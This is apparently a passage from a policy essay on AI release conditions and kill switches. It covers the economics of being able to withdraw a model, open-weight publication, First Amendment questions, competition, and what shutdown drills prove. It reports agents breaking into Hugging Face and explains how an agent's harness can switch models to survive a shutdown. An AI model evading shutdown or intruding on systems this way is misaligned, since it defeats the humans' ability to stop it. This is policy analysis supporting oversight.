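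Paragraph 4 applies if the developer wants to publish the weights. The assessor would fine-tune a copy to remove its safeguards and measure how well the altered model finds and exploits flaws. If it performs much better than any public model, the developer could keep the model hosted, train a less dangerous version, or wait until equally capable weights are public. Unlike the first drafts of SB 1047, the clause does not require anyone to recall downloaded copies.

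The wording leaves the authority to set the threshold and decide when a permanent risk is "acceptable". Legislators could narrow the second decision by listing the harms that matter, as SB 1047 did.

### What the ability to withdraw is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the basic argument for paying to keep a decision reversible in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when its value as wilderness was uncertain. If people will learn more later, an irreversible decision has a further disadvantage, because it prevents them from using what they learn. This holds even for someone who is indifferent to risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein extended the argument in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), proposing that society sometimes pay a premium to keep its options open.

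An invented example shows how this works for a model. A release brings benefits of $10 million a year for five years. There is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that causes $30 million of harm a year while people use it. Ignoring interest, a sound model is worth $50 million. A flawed one loses $20 million a year, or $100 million if nobody can withdraw it. In millions of dollars, the expected value of an irreversible release is:

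0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−100) = 45 − 10 = 35

If the developer finds the flaw and withdraws the model after one year, the flawed model loses only $20 million:

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−20) = 45 − 2 = 43

The ability to withdraw the model is therefore worth $8 million. The developer pays for it only while the model is in use, which is five years for a sound model and one year for a flawed one. The average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 years, so reversibility is worth paying for if drills, fallbacks and staff cost less than about $1.7 million a year ($8 million ÷ 4.6).

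That figure falls quickly if the flaw takes longer to find:

| Withdrawal of a flawed model | Expected value ($ million) | Gain over an irreversible release ($ million) | Highest yearly cost worth paying ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 43 | 8 | 1.7 |
| After two years | 41 | 6 | 1.3 |
| After three years | 39 | 4 | 0.8 |
| After four years | 37 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Never | 35 | 0 | 0 |

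Being able to stop a model within an hour is of little use if its developer takes four years to notice a fault. Spending on monitoring may therefore do more good than speeding up shutdown.

Whether the harm ends when the model stops matters just as much. Suppose half the harm continues because faulty summaries remain in patients' files. After withdrawal at the end of the first year, the flawed model still causes $15 million of harm in each of the next four years, for a total loss of $80 million instead of $20 million. The expected value falls from $43 million to $37 million, and reversibility is worth only about $0.4 million a year. If more than two-thirds of the harm continued, withdrawal would make things worse, because each year society would lose $10 million of benefits and prevent less than $10 million of harm.

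The same figures support a heavier burden of proof for published weights. A perfect test before release would keep every flawed model off the market and raise the expected value to $45 million. That is a gain of $2 million if the developer can withdraw the model after a year and $10 million if it can't, so testing is five times as valuable when the release is permanent.

These calculations include everyone's gains and losses, but a developer considers mainly its own. If other people would bear most of the $30 million loss, the developer may not spend even $1 million a year on reversibility, although society would benefit. This is the main reason to require reversibility by law rather than leave the decision to the market. Requiring financial security would make developers bear more of the cost. To cover the full harm from a flaw, a developer would need $30 million of security for a model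 it could withdraw after a year and $150 million for published weights.

### Open weights and the cost of waiting

Supporters of open models object that paragraph 4 would deprive defenders of useful tools. According to Reason, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the solution was "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company had good reason to think so, because its investigators had turned to an open-weight model when hosted models blocked their requests.

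Paragraph 4 would leave that model available and would not affect models below the threshold. It would mainly delay the first open-weight release with a given dangerous capability. Vetted defenders could use the hosted version in the meantime if its safeguards allowed their work. But the exemption for equally capable public weights would apply only after somebody had published such weights, most likely in a country without such a law. American or European developers of the most capable open models would therefore have to let foreign competitors publish first. This would hurt them commercially, and if foreign developers published within weeks, the delay would improve public safety very little.

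Delay is also a drawback for hosted models. A May draft of the White House order gave the government 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Adam Thierer's comparison with commercial drones fits the AI Kill Switch Act poorly, but it is a serious warning about a release condition, because developers would need approval before release.

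Sunstein recognised that precautions can themselves cause irreversible losses. If a model could find a flaw in hospital software but the authority delays the model's release by three months, criminals may find the flaw first, and releasing the model later would not recover the lost time.

The earlier example shows roughly how long a wait is justified, assuming any delay comes out of the model's five useful years. A perfect test would justify a wait of up to 81 days if the developer could withdraw a flawed model after a year, and about 13 months if it could never withdraw it. If the test caught only half of all flaws, the limits would be about 40 days and seven and a half months. On these figures, a 30-day review of a hosted model is reasonable and a 90-day review is too long, while a much longer review is justified for published weights. Different assumptions would change the limits, but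 a law should probably not set the same review period for hosted models and published weights.

A reversible release can also go ahead despite much greater uncertainty. If the chance of a flaw were 50% instead of 10%, the expected value would be minus $25 million for an irreversible release, but plus $15 million for one the developer could withdraw after a year. A developer that proved it could withdraw a model might therefore deserve permission to release it sooner, starting with the people who need it to defend their systems.

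### Free speech in the United States

In the United States, a release condition would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission before someone may publish. In *Bernstein*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that requiring export licences for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, but another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. A developer would argue that publishing model weights deserves the same protection as publishing source code.

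Rozenshtein disagreed in a 2024 Lawfare article, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argued that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, whereas weights are long lists of numbers that mean almost nothing to a human reader. This is a good distinction, though researchers do study weights and publish them for one another. The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) also helps the government. The Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of the app affected free speech, but upheld the law because it served national security and did not target particular opinions.

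Paragraph 2 of the model clause is relatively safe, because it regulates how a company operates a service. Its main weakness is the open question of whether a model's answers count as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit against Character Technologies was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage.

Paragraph 4 is much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because it requires permission to publish. Its short deadlines and quick court review follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court set conditions for licensing films. But *Freedman* also placed the burden of proof on the censor. If a court applied that rule to model weights, the government would have to prove that a release was too dangerous, and the central idea of paragraph 4 would fail. Legislators could prepare for this by giving the authority access to the model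 early enough to gather its own evidence.

### Large firms and political favour

Reason warns that mandatory shutdown rules could seriously harm competition, and a release condition would probably harm it more, since a company has to comply before it has earned anything from the model. OpenAI or Google can keep staff ready for a drill at any hour and set aside $30 million, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank can't. It might be able to buy insurance instead, because a 10% chance of $30 million in harm is an expected loss of $3 million, though an insurer would charge more than that to cover its own costs and uncertainty. For published weights the expected loss would be $15 million, which would shut out most small developers if the law required financial security for them too. This is one reason paragraph 4 relies on evidence alone.

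The AI Kill Switch Act avoids some of this problem by exempting companies below $500 million in revenue. A release condition should not include this exemption, because a small company can publish a dangerous model as easily as a large one. A public body could instead run the drills for a fixed fee and publish software for logging and cutting off users, so that small developers would not have to build their own.

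Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that letting officials help choose who gets early access could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. The executive order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, according to Mondaq, so his concern is reasonable even though the framework is voluntary. A compulsory condition would give officials more power to delay a company they disliked. The 30-day limit and the right of appeal would help, but a classified threshold like the one in the order would make an appeal difficult. The model clause therefore requires the authority to publish its threshold, even if some of the test questions have to stay secret.

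### How much a drill proves

A developer could pass every drill and still be unable to stop an agent that had started on its servers. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. The harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can send the same instructions to another company's model or to an open-weight one.

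Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee success. That standard is too demanding, since a shutdown that forces an agent to switch models may still slow it down or leave it with a weaker one. But his argument is a good reason to include an agent with a second model supplier in the drill. The developer might have to trace which accounts the agent had used and warn the other company, which would test whether competitors can reach each other's staff on a Sunday morning. No single developer can be responsible for stopping every copy of a harness, so this part of the drill should measure how quickly the developer passes on the warning.

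The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that most experts consider kill switches impractical for AI, partly because large models run in many data centres with backup systems meant to keep them running. For a hosted model, this is a reason to hold shutdown drills. An assessor could find that an automatic backup restarts the model after a shutdown, and the developer could fix the fault before release. The drills should concentrate on coordination between sites, because stopping AI within a single building or data centre could be "trivially easy", according to Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND.

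Thierer's worry that companies would do only what the official standard requires is harder to answer, because they might rehearse the official scenario and neglect everything else. Surprise scenarios and repeat drills after every major change to the servers would each reduce this problem. The assessor could also publish each developer's time instead of a simple pass, so that a developer that passed in 55 minutes would still have a reason to catch up with one that took five.
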